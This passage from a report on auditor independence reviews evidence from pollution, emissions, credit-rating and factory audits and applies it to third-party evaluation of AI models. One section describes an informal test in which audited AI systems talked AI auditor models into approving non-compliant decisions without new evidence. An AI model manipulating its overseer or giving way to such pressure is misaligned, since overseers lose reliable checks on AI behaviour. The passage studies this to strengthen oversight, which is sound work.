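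In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. They scored each auditor on how far its readings differed from the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

To compare the two systems, the researchers also needed true readings from plants under the old rules. In the last season of the second year, they sent the same colleges to back-check a sample of those plants without warning the auditors. They did not share the results with the Board or use them to set anyone's pay. About six months after the final audits, they measured pollution again at 408 plants in both groups.

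### What the second team found

The gap was large for suspended particulate matter, the fine dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors under the old rules reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but 59% of the back-checks exceeded it. Seventy-three percent of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks.

The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the back-checks did not. Both would have clustered there if plants had spent only as much on cleaning as the law required, or if the state had set the limit at a level that most plants could just reach, so neither of these innocent explanations fits. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors reported. An auditor has no reason to hide an excellent result from a client's regulator, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to report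 a narrow pass by default than to measure and document a very low reading.

The pattern held for all the pollutants, and the new rules reduced it sharply. The table compares auditors' readings with back-checks of the same plants in the final season.

| Auditors' readings compared with back-checks | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Excess share of readings within the limit | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
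| Excess share between 75% and 100% of the limit | 27 percentage points | 9 percentage points |
| Average understatement of pollution | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |

False reports of compliance thus fell by about 80%. The understatement under the old rules was large. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, one standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment. An understatement of 0.30 standard deviations is therefore about 61 milligrams per litre, or about twice the limit of 30. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. For chimney dust, 39% of auditors' readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

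Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. The improvement therefore did not come from more honest firms volunteering for the new system. An estimate that also takes the back-checks into account is similar in size but less certain, because fewer plants had back-checks, and it could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

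Duflo and colleagues call the old system "largely corrupted", but they measured false readings and did not document a deal between any particular plant and its auditor. The low prices and the interviews make it likely that many plants knew they were buying false reports. An auditor could also have produced the same kind of report while cheating its client, by charging for measurements it never took.

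### Cleaner plants, but only some of them

Plants under the new rules went on to pollute less than plants under the old rules, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. Yet the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and most of them still broke the law afterwards.

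The Board's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found a plant's pollution at less than 1.5 times the limit, the Board threatened closure or cut off its utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. An honest audit therefore put only the worst polluters at serious risk.

The estimate of 0.21 also depends on a few plants under the old rules with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine because the same plants had records of violations and high levels of other pollutants. They estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, but warn that these figures are far from definitive.

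### Four changes at once

The sample was too small to test each change separately, so the experiment can't show which changes made auditors more honest. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. An auditor who never faces a back-check can take the higher fee and still sell a false report. If plants can choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with back-checks. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

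Some evidence helps separate the effects of the accuracy bonus and the back-checks. Under the new rules, reported pollution fell during the first year, then rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. The bonus probably helped, but all auditors under these rules became eligible at the same time, so another change that season could have contributed. Under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately after one of their plants had received a back-check, which suggests that the risk of exposure improves accuracy on its own.

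Higher pay alone is unlikely to have worked. The new fee was 21,000 rupees above the old average price, but doing the work properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than not measuring at all. Even at the new fee, an average auditor who switched from inventing readings to taking them would have earned slightly less than before.

Two years is also a short time to test a defence against collusion. Kofman and Lawarree's model assumed that the second auditor could not be corrupted, and the engineering colleges may have been nearly incorruptible while the arrangement was new. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects could weaken if back-checkers began colluding with auditors.

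### Choosing the auditor and paying it

Laboratory experiments can separate some of the changes that the Gujarat reform combined. In *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) set up experimental markets in which they could directly observe violations of auditor independence. When they moved the power to hire and fire the auditor from managers to investors, the proportion of violations fell significantly. Their analysis also suggests that fewer violations increased the total gains from trade in these markets. *Does regulator designation of auditors improve independence?* reports that, in an experiment with 81 Chinese auditors, independence improved when the regulator designated the auditor.

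In these comparisons, the party that hires the auditor may also control the fee. *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, by Pensamiento and Valdés, separates these two roles. Social audits are outside checks on how responsibly a supplier behaves, for example towards its workers. The participants, about 20 years old on average, played suppliers and auditors over six rounds. Each auditor saw ambiguous evidence about whether its supplier was good or bad, then had to report which it was. A good report earned the supplier a reward, and an accurate report earned money for a non-profit organisation.

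The auditor received the same fee of 60 tokens in every version of the game. In one version the supplier neither chose nor paid the auditor, in another it only paid, and in another it did both. A supplier that could choose saw how often each auditor had previously given good reports. The auditor it picked saved 50 tokens in costs, or 25 in a second run of the experiment. An incorrect report carried a 5% chance of a 25-token fine, an average of only 1.25 tokens.

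When being picked was worth 50 tokens, auditors rated the supplier as good 74% of the time if it chose and paid them, 60% if it only paid them, and 64% if it did neither. When being picked was worth 25 tokens, the overall differences could have been due to chance. But when the evidence pointed to a bad supplier, auditors rated it as good 42% of the time if it had chosen them, compared with about 20% in the other two versions. This difference was statistically significant only where the evidence against the supplier was strongest.

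Payment alone therefore had no detectable effect, but choice did. This is encouraging for AI evaluation, where developers' money may be hard to replace. An important limit is that the fee was fixed and the auditor had no costly search to carry out, so a developer that only pays could still influence a real evaluator by refusing to fund more thorough tests.

The participants were also more honest than a purely selfish auditor would have been. In Pensamiento and Valdés's model, such an auditor always gives a good report when suppliers can choose their auditor, since future business is worth far more than the expected fine. But when being picked was worth 25 tokens and the evidence pointed to a bad supplier, auditors whom suppliers could choose reported it as bad 58% of the time. Economic models of side payments may therefore overstate how many auditors will give in, at least when the sums are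 small and the auditors are students in a laboratory.

The lenient auditors mostly seem to have known they were being lenient. Pensamiento and Valdés asked them how likely it was that the supplier was good, and found no sign that being chosen made them more optimistic. The researchers instead attribute the leniency partly to reciprocity, the wish to return a favour. In the higher-stakes run, the extra leniency appeared among auditors whom a supplier had picked and among those who reported feeling strongly obliged to it. But suppliers tended to pick auditors with lenient records, so some of those they picked may have been lenient already.

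Suppliers who chose their auditor did not expect more leniency than the others did. Auditors favoured them without any arrangement between the two sides, which falls short of collusion. Suppliers still rewarded this leniency. An auditor that had given good reports more than 80% of the time was picked in 65% of later rounds, compared with only 34% to 42% for less lenient auditors. A developer that hires whichever evaluator has been easiest to work with could similarly end up with a lenient one, even if the two never discuss leniency.

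### Bias without a corrupt intention

Auditors know when they have invented a pollution reading, but when a finding depends more on judgement, they may come to believe the version that suits the client. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this process moral seduction and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

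Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, ran three experiments on whether conflicts of interest bias judgement. The first involved 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms. Each auditor read five short cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. In one case, a sporting-goods retailer sold one-year, three-year and lifetime memberships and counted all the fees as income for the current year. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half read that they worked for an outside investor considering a stake in it.

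Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts in 29% of cases, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor (p = 0.037). When they gave their own valuations, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant. The eight-point difference in approvals is modest, but it came from a few words in a hypothetical case, with no fee, real client or future contract. The auditors also had unusual reason to be careful, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and had signed a consent form entitled "Auditor independence and bias".

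The client's identity affected how participants judged the accounts, but the experiment can't show which group was right because the rules were too vague. Those working for the company may have been too lenient, or those working for the investor too harsh.

For the other two experiments, Moore and colleagues recruited members of the public and students. Groups of four negotiated the sale of a fictional company, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. As a benchmark, a panel of eight accounting and finance professors had agreed on a valuation of $14 million. The advisers first made public recommendations to their clients, then gave a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. They were told to make the private valuation as impartial as possible, and they earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the benchmark.

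In the experiment that varied the advisers' pay, sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Everyone had read the same information and stood to gain by ignoring the client's interests at this stage. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'.

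The type of pay made no significant difference to these private valuations. Some advisers earned a fixed fee, some shared in the client's gains and some hoped for future business from the client. But the experiment had only 56 advisers across six combinations of role and pay, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Pay did affect the public reports. Advisers hoping for future business endorsed the client's valuation without changes only 17% of the time, compared with about half the time for the others. When they suggested changes, two thirds of the suggestions pushed the price further in the client's favour.

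The last experiment varied how well advisers knew their clients and paid them all a fixed fee. Sellers' advisers put the value at $16.5 million, while buyers' advisers put it at $11.3 million. Advisers who never met their clients seemed somewhat less biased, but the difference could have been due to chance. Of all advisers, 57% bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors' valuations, but only 25% were.

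Moore and colleagues conclude that heavier legal penalties, such as those in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, rest on the doubtful assumption that auditors know when they are biased and could stop if they chose to. But the advisers in the experiments faced no threat of punishment, so the results do not show that penalties fail. The advisers had also just argued publicly for one side, and may have repeated their public positions in private to appear consistent. The experiments are therefore more comparable to an AI evaluator that must judge safeguards it helped design, or a safety case it helped defend, than to one that only runs tests and has not argued for the developer.

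Pensamiento and Valdés found that auditors gave lenient reports without holding lenient beliefs, while Moore and colleagues found that beliefs became more lenient too. The difference may lie in the evidence. Auditors in the supplier game could calculate a probability from the evidence they saw, which left little room for self-deception. Nobody can calculate the value of a fictional company this way, so an adviser can emphasise the favourable facts without noticing.

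### Language models as auditors

Developers and evaluators increasingly use AI systems to review other AI systems' work. A language model has no career to protect, but an audited party might still persuade it to drop a finding. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, describes an informal test of this with 150 invented cases. The cases covered purchasing decisions, access requests and disclosures in model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's performance and weaknesses.

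In each case, one AI system made a decision and gave some evidence for it, but not enough to satisfy the stated policy. A second system, the auditor, gave a private first verdict. The audited system could then usually reply before the auditor gave its final verdict. The blog's author counted a failure whenever the auditor first found a problem, received no new evidence and still finally declared the decision compliant, with or without caveats.

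In one model-card case, a system met its overall target but performed poorly for some small-business customers. The auditor correctly objected that the evidence did not satisfy the policy on such weaknesses. The audited system conceded the gap and proposed to disclose it and leave the rest to follow-up testing. Replies like this turned an objection into approval in 12% of cases. The rate fell to 4% when the auditor was told not to accept confidence or a polished explanation in place of evidence. The remaining failures were all in model-card cases, especially those where the audited system could read the auditor's full reasoning and address its exact doubt.

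Without a reply, the auditor made no such errors in 25 cases. With so few cases, an auditor that wrongly approves one in nine would still make no errors about one time in twenty. The author does not name the models, and other models or cases might give quite different rates. The cases were deliberately borderline, so 12% is not an estimate of how often AI auditors give way in ordinary use.

Not every change of verdict was necessarily a mistake. The author acknowledges that a reply with no new facts can still show that the auditor misread the old ones. The author suggests letting an auditor withdraw an objection only if it receives the missing evidence or explains why the evidence was unnecessary. Human evaluators could follow the same rule when a developer comments on a draft, and the record of objections and answers that Brundage and colleagues want would show whether they did.

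### Without an agreed reading

In some ways an AI model is easier to back-check than a factory. A plant's emissions can change in the ten days between two visits, but a developer can preserve a model snapshot exactly, and a second team can run the same tests with the same tools and token budget. A back-check should therefore expose invented results at least as well as it did in Gujarat.

It is difficult to decide what an accurate result would be in an AI evaluation. In Gujarat, auditors and back-checkers used the same standard procedures to measure the same pollutants, and the law set the limit. Two competent AI evaluators, however, may choose different tools, prompts and budgets, and they have no standard instrument to determine which of them measured the model's true ability.

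Copying Gujarat's bonus for accuracy would be risky, because an evaluator that earned more when its score matched a second team's would do best by using whatever methods it expected that team to use. An evaluator that found a danger everyone else had missed would look the least accurate and earn less. A bonus could more safely reward things that a second team can check directly, such as whether the report gives the correct model version, budget and number of attempts.

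Sample size also matters. Duflo and colleagues compared more than 1,100 pairs of readings, so they could detect an average bias even though any single pair might differ for innocent reasons. An evaluator of frontier models may produce only a handful of major reports a year. If its findings are somewhat more favourable than a second team's, distinguishing bias from ordinary disagreement could take many years.

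The evidence on who chooses the auditor applies more easily to AI, because an outside body can assign an evaluator without knowing the right answer in advance. But it would need enough evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms working in each year of the experiment, while few organisations can test frontier models. Assignment would also do less to reduce sincere bias, because an evaluator that has worked closely with a developer may judge ambiguous evidence in the developer's favour regardless of who assigned it.

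Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman that could partly replace the missing instrument, in which the person in charge secretly changes the thing under inspection and sees whether the inspector reports the change. For AI, a regulator could have a dangerous ability trained into a test model, or a gap left in its safeguards, and give the model to an evaluator as if it were an ordinary candidate for release. The regulator would then know what the evaluator's report should say. But the regulator would probably need the developer's help to prepare such a model, and a developer that wanted its evaluator to do well could tell the evaluator which model contained the planted flaw.

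## Statistical studies of inspection and rating markets

Few regulators pay for back-checks like those in Gujarat, and researchers can't run them years after the inspections. Researchers instead search the inspectors' own records for patterns that honest inspectors would rarely produce, such as the cluster of readings just below the legal limit in Gujarat. They also look for results that are too similar, and for inspectors who become more lenient when they can earn more by being lenient.

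Nobody observes a deal this way. A suspicious pattern is only as good as the researcher's case against the innocent explanations for it.

### Smog checks in Mexico City

In 2003, cars in Mexico City's Federal District had to pass an emissions test twice a year at one of 80 licensed centres, nearly all of them private. To make cheating difficult, the government required surveillance cameras and made unannounced inspections. A computer also read the emissions directly from the tailpipe, so technicians couldn't type in a false result. But they did type in the car's registration details, so they could test a clean car, known as a donor car, under the registration of a dirty one whose owner had paid them. A developer might similarly have one AI model tested and another certified.

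Oliva (2015), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, found a way to detect this trick in the test records. Two tests of one car usually give more similar readings than tests of two different cars. If a donor car stands in for the next customer's car, successive records from the same testing lane will look alike even though they name different vehicles. Oliva had records for 1.6 million vehicles, with readings for three pollutants and oxygen. For each centre she estimated an equation of this form:

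reading = γ × previous reading in the lane + effect of the car's own characteristics + error

The characteristics include brand, engine size, age and mileage. Once the equation accounts for them, the previous car's readings should not help predict the current car's, so γ should be zero at an honest centre. Oliva tested all four gases together, using the conventional 5% threshold, and reports evidence of cheating at 63 of the 80 centres in a 2012 manuscript of the paper. If every centre had been honest, about four would have crossed that threshold by chance.

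The main rival explanation is that similar cars arrive together. For example, a company might bring in several badly maintained vans on the same morning. Every centre had more than one lane, and cars that arrived together would normally have spread across them, so Oliva also accounted for readings taken in neighbouring lanes at about the same time. In another check, she shuffled the order of tests within each lane and part of the day. A morning full of similar vans would look just as uniform after shuffling, but at 75 centres the real sequence had more near-identical consecutive readings than the shuffled ones.

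Other details point to donor cars. The similarity was stronger for tests less than five minutes apart than for tests 15 to 20 minutes apart, which fits because a technician saves time by leaving the same car connected. At the most suspicious centres, a car's age was a poor predictor of its recorded emissions, as expected if the readings came from other cars. Air temperature, which does not depend on which car is tested, was still linked to emissions at those centres.

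Although most centres apparently took bribes, most of their customers didn't pay one. At the centres with little sign of cheating, 75.9% of tests ended in a pass, compared with 78.6% overall. If a bribe guarantees a pass, roughly 11% of tests must have been fraudulent to produce this difference. Oliva's fuller model, which accounts for retests and their price, estimates that 9.6% of the owners of older cars paid a bribe of about $20. She considers this a lower bound, because owners of dirty cars probably avoided the honest centres and so made the honest pass rate look too high.

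This method comes unusually close to showing intent, because a technician is unlikely to repeatedly leave one car connected and enter another car's details by accident. In 2002, newspaper reporters took a car with illegal emissions to seven randomly chosen centres, and six supplied a certificate for a "tip" of $5 to $40. The problem persisted after it became public. *Mexico cracks down on capital's car pollution* (2016) describes new rules that the government announced 13 years after Oliva's data, again to prevent corruption at inspection centres.

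### Competing test stations in New York

Inspectors can also be lenient without leaving the physical trace that donor cars leave. In those cases, researchers have to compare inspectors who have different reasons to be lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) did this with 28 million emissions tests from 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010.

The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete on price. Most also repaired cars, and a loyal customer could bring in far more than the test fee. Annual service and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost over $2,200. Drivers who failed a test were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year, so future business served as a side payment that drivers never had to offer.

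Bennett and colleagues counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and compared pass rates across stations with different numbers of rivals. Pass rates were about 0.07 percentage points higher for each additional rival, or 0.09 points after accounting for the neighbourhood and the cars' make, model, age and mileage. Because only 7% of cars failed, one extra rival meant a pass for about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The first rival had roughly three times this effect, and pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth.

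The main objection is that stations are not located at random. Drivers in crowded areas may look after their cars better, or mechanics there may learn more from one another about getting a car through a test. Bennett and colleagues used several comparisons to address this.

Some stations tested only the vehicles of their own organisation, such as a police department or a utility, and had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby stations. Competition also had no detectable effect on pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners rarely switched stations. New stations, which did not yet have regular customers, responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones.

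The most persuasive comparison is between older and newer cars, because the rules made cheating easier with the older ones. The test read each car's onboard computer, and a mechanic could erase the faults stored in it. The computer would then list some of its self-checks as incomplete until someone had driven the car for a while. The rules allowed two incomplete checks for cars built between 1996 and 2000 but only one for newer cars. Each additional rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about a quarter of a percentage point and had almost no effect on newer ones. Better maintenance in neighbourhoods with more rivals could hardly explain a break at exactly the model year where the rule changed.

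That is good evidence of manipulation, but weaker evidence of collusion. Drivers may have believed that their cars were clean. Inspectors earned hourly wages, and undercover operations had rarely found bribes to individual inspectors. Stations with a conflict of interest may have reported many of the false passes without any understanding with the drivers.

Competition doesn't always encourage dishonesty. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) presents a study in which competition in companies' product markets deterred misconduct, and companies that misbehaved did worse against their rivals afterwards. Competition could have the opposite effect in emissions testing because the customers' interests differ. Customers who dislike a company's misconduct can switch to a competitor, whereas the driver of a dirty car has reason to leave an honest testing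 station. A developer with an unsafe model similarly has reason to leave an honest evaluator.

### When Standard and Poor's began charging issuers

A study that compares many inspectors at one moment cannot rule out every other difference between them. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by following one inspector through a change in who pays it. In July 1974, the credit-rating agency Standard and Poor's (S&P) stopped charging investors for its bond ratings and began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its competitor Moody's had made the same change in 1970.

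*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. In a 2011 summary of the paper, Jiang and colleagues put the average increase at about 20% of a rating category and estimated that this lowered a bond's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

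The comparison with Moody's rules out the explanation that bonds in general became safer after 1974, because Moody's ratings of the same bonds would have risen too. S&P may still have been correcting ratings that had been too harsh. Jiang and colleagues address this possibility by showing that the increase was confined to bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or had lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. An agency correcting a general bias would have had no obvious reason to raise only those ratings. However, the study covers one change at one agency, and something else at S&P in 1974 could in principle have affected only those bonds.

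The matching ratings after 1974 do not show that either agency was accurate. Moody's charged issuers throughout the period, so it may have been inflating its ratings all along. Agreement between two evaluators paid by AI developers would likewise not show that either was accurate.

Bond ratings are easier to check than most certificates because a bad bond may eventually default. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, used defaults to test whether agencies favoured familiar clients. Companies with a longer relationship with an agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but they did not default less often. They should have if agencies had simply learned that these companies were sounder than they looked. Investors seem to have noticed, because they demanded a lower price for these companies' bonds.

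Ratings shopping can produce the same pattern without a dishonest agency. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* estimates how favourably each agency tends to view each company and finds that companies more often get new bonds rated by the agencies that already view them favourably. Issuers often delay the less favourable ratings until after the sale. Bonds with these favourable ratings were more likely to default. A regulator that saw only the defaults might suspect corruption when the issuer had chosen an agency that sincerely viewed it favourably.

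Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends charging issuers for ratings, arguing that this produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It notes that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often. This is a fair point about how well the agencies ranked securities, but if an agency inflated every rating by one step, the ranking would stay the same. A certificate that a model is safe enough is a claim about the model's absolute level of safety, and a correct ranking is weak evidence for that.

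### Factory auditors who return

The fourth approach compares different auditors at the same site. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, which one large auditing firm carried out between 2004 and 2009. International brands commissioned most of these audits to check whether suppliers followed rules on matters such as child labour, wages and fire exits. The study counted the violations in each report, 6.5 on average, and compared successive audits of each factory, so a factory's permanent features, such as its industry, could not explain the differences.

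Audit teams reported 4% fewer violations when at least one member had visited the factory before. They reported 8% fewer, a drop from about 6.5 to 5.9, when the supplier or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit.

Returning auditors may report fewer violations because factories improve between visits. Auditors reported almost one violation fewer on a second visit than on a first, so Short and colleagues compared teams at the same stage in a factory's sequence of audits. The auditing firm might also have sent auditors back to factories that were already improving, but its managers said they assigned staff by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader. They also said that brands nearly always decided who would pay for the audit.

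Other results suggest that such gaps can arise without collusion. Teams that included both men and women reported 7% more violations than all-male teams, a difference about as large as the one between supplier-paid and brand-paid audits. Bribery is an unlikely explanation for that difference. Better-trained teams also reported more violations. Auditors notice different things, and some are more willing than others to write up a minor problem. Short and colleagues could not identify why the auditors' decisions differed.

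There was also no independent count of the true violations. A returning auditor may have become friendly with the managers, or may have stopped looking in places that were clean last time. Or a newcomer may have written up practices that an auditor who knew the factory correctly recognised as harmless. In any of these cases the brand could sensibly rotate its auditors, since a new team would at least show whether the earlier findings held up, but it would need evidence beyond the numbers to accuse anyone.

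### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is a rare example of an AI audit mandate in operation. It requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Its main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

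For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for these audits on the websites and job listings of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted one. An employer with no posted audit wasn't necessarily breaking the law, which leaves employers considerable discretion to decide whether their tools fall within its scope. The employer might have no such tool, might have decided that its tool didn't count, or might be ignoring the law. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

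Nearly all the audits in the 18 reports showed impact ratios above 0.8. In Gujarat, a similar excess of passing results was a sign of false readings. Here the published results could be accurate and still misleading, because an employer with a poor result could stop using the tool or decide that the law did not apply, and publish nothing. The reports therefore provide very little evidence about whether auditors were honest.

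The New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors, in effect back-checking the regulator, reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases. The department also relied largely on complaints, which job applicants are unlikely to file if they do not know that software rejected them.

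A regulator can learn something from a missing report only if it knows that the report should exist. A mandate can therefore fail as a source of evidence before anyone asks about collusion.

### A few dozen reports, none of them alike

A regulator of frontier AI might see a few dozen evaluation reports a year, on different models and dangers and with different tests. This makes clustering hard to detect, because detection requires many results on one scale with a known limit. Similarities between reports are also hard to interpret, because honest evaluators share tests and report templates, and successive models from one developer are alike. If results change from one year to the next, a change in who pays would be only one possible cause, because the models, the tests and the evaluators' skills can change too.

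A regulator needs enough reports to detect whether evaluators chosen by developers are more lenient than evaluators assigned by someone else. The table gives the approximate number of reports it would need from each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level. It assumes that the models in both groups are equally safe and that the reports are independent.

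| Passes from assigned evaluators | Passes from chosen evaluators | Reports needed from each group |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | 93% | 10 |
| 70% | 90% | 60 |
| 80% | 90% | 200 |
| 93% | 93.07% | 2 million |

The first row uses the figures for chimney dust in Gujarat, and the last uses the effect that Bennett and colleagues found for one additional rival in New York. With 40 reports a year divided equally between the groups, a regulator could detect bias on Gujarat's scale within the first year. It would need three years to detect the gap in the second row and ten for the third, by which time the reports would concern different technology. It would never detect the New York effect.

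The regulator can get a much larger sample by analysing a model's attempts at individual tasks, since one evaluation can contain thousands of them. These attempts are the AI counterpart of the individual gas readings that Oliva analysed instead of certificates. Developers usually run language models with some randomness, so a model rarely repeats a long answer word for word. If long identical answers appeared in runs that the evaluator described as separate, or in tests of two supposedly different models, someone might have copied them. The cause could also be innocent, such as software that reuses stored answers, but an evaluator could document that. This method would catch invented or recycled results, but not a staged evaluation, in which every logged attempt is real.

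Comparing two evaluators' verdicts on the same models is also useful because it removes the effect of differences between models, as Jiang and colleagues did with bonds. If one evaluator reached the milder conclusion on ten of twelve shared models, the chance of a split at least that uneven would be about 4% if neither evaluator tended to be milder than the other. The milder evaluator might still be more accurate, or less skilled at finding dangers.

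A regulator that has both the draft and the final report can count how many of the changes made after the developer's comments softened a finding. Most of these changes will probably soften findings even when everyone is honest, because a developer has little reason to point out errors that make its model look better. A finding softened without new evidence is a stronger sign of collusion.

Catastrophes are too rare to test AI safety evaluations the way defaults test bond ratings, but smaller failures occur sooner. If outsiders repeatedly broke safeguards within days of one evaluator approving them, but seldom broke safeguards approved by other evaluators, the regulator would have reason to examine the first evaluator's methods.

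All these signals will sometimes flag honest evaluators. Suppose a regulator follows eight evaluators and checks each for four independent signals a year, at the 5% threshold. Even if all eight are honest, the regulator will get at least one false alarm in about four years out of five. Publishing a false alarm could ruin an innocent organisation in a field that has few evaluators. The regulator would do better to keep alarms confidential and use them to decide which evaluations to repeat.

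## Certification failures in other industries

Statistical patterns can give a regulator reason to suspect an evaluator, but the regulator usually needs documents and testimony to learn what the evaluator knew. Courts and official inquiries have gathered such evidence on failures in other industries, including faulty breast implants, a collapsed mining dam, two crashes of a new airliner and a scheme to cheat inspections of bank audits. The certifiers' part in these failures ranged from missing a client's fraud to deceiving their own regulator.

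### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants around the world for almost two decades. Then investigators discovered that it was passing off low-grade industrial silicone as a much more expensive medical product, as Reuters reported in Physician's Weekly. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the implants until PIP closed in 2010. The certifier's inspectors announced their visits in advance, so PIP could hide the industrial silicone before they arrived.

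In its defense, TÜV Rheinland maintained that its task was to inspect the manufacturing process, not to check the implants themselves, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). It also called PIP's fraud "undetectable" (Medical Xpress, 2018).

In 2013 a French court found the certifier TÜV Rheinland liable over faulty breast implants. An appeals court cleared it in 2015, so about 1,700 women had to repay their compensation. In October 2018 France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, overturned the 2015 ruling and held that the certifier's obligations included checking the implants. In a separate case, a court in Toulon ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 to each plaintiff. Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants* puts the number of victims in that claim at 20,000, across 14 countries.

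In February 2021 an appeals court in Aix-en-Provence ordered damages for more than 13,000 women and explained how the certifier could have caught the fraud. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) quotes the court's finding of an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP had bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it had made. As a hypothetical example, if each implant takes 300 grams of gel, a manufacturer that has bought one tonne of approved gel can fill about 3,300 implants. If it sold 10,000, an inspector who compared the purchase and sales records would ask what was in the rest, even if the industrial silicone was hidden during the visit.

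The Court of Cassation returned to the subject in January and June 2024. According to *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025), the court held that the certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by particular facts, that could have revealed the defect.

These rulings concern what TÜV Rheinland should have noticed, not whether it knew. PIP paid TÜV Rheinland's fees, as clients of other European device certifiers do, so the certifier had a conflict of interest. But a court convicted PIP of fraud, and the evidence is consistent with PIP having deceived a certifier whose inspections were too weak. The women pursued TÜV Rheinland because PIP was bankrupt and could not pay them, as the Associated Press explained in Courthouse News. A liability ruling against a certifier can therefore reflect who still has money as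 well as who did the most harm.

The European Union's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires certifiers to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. The dispute over what TÜV Rheinland was supposed to check is just as relevant to AI. An evaluator that reviewed only a developer's testing process could make the same defence after an accident, even though customers had taken its certificate to be about the model itself.

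### Brumadinho and TÜV SÜD

On 25 January 2019, a mining-waste dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil. It released nearly 13 million cubic metres of toxic sludge, according to The Rio Times, and killed 270 people and two unborn babies. Four months earlier, a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a Munich certifier separate from TÜV Rheinland, had certified the dam as stable.

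TÜV SÜD's staff appear to have had much clearer warnings than the inspectors at PIP. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit that tracks claims against companies, writes that the subsidiary reported problems with the dam's drainage in March 2018, but its recommendations had little effect. Its employees then found during an inspection that the dam did not meet the required stability factors. According to the Centre, they could have refused to issue a declaration, but instead adopted new and faulty calculation methods under which the dam passed.

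A stability factor is the ratio of a dam's strength to the forces acting on it. At a factor of 1 the dam only just holds, so engineers require a margin above that. The calculated strength depends on how they expect wet mining waste to behave, so a different assumption can turn a fail into a pass without any change to the dam. Engineers sometimes have good reason to change a method. Fixing the method in advance, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for AI audits, makes it easier to tell whether they would have looked for a new one if the dam had passed under the old one.

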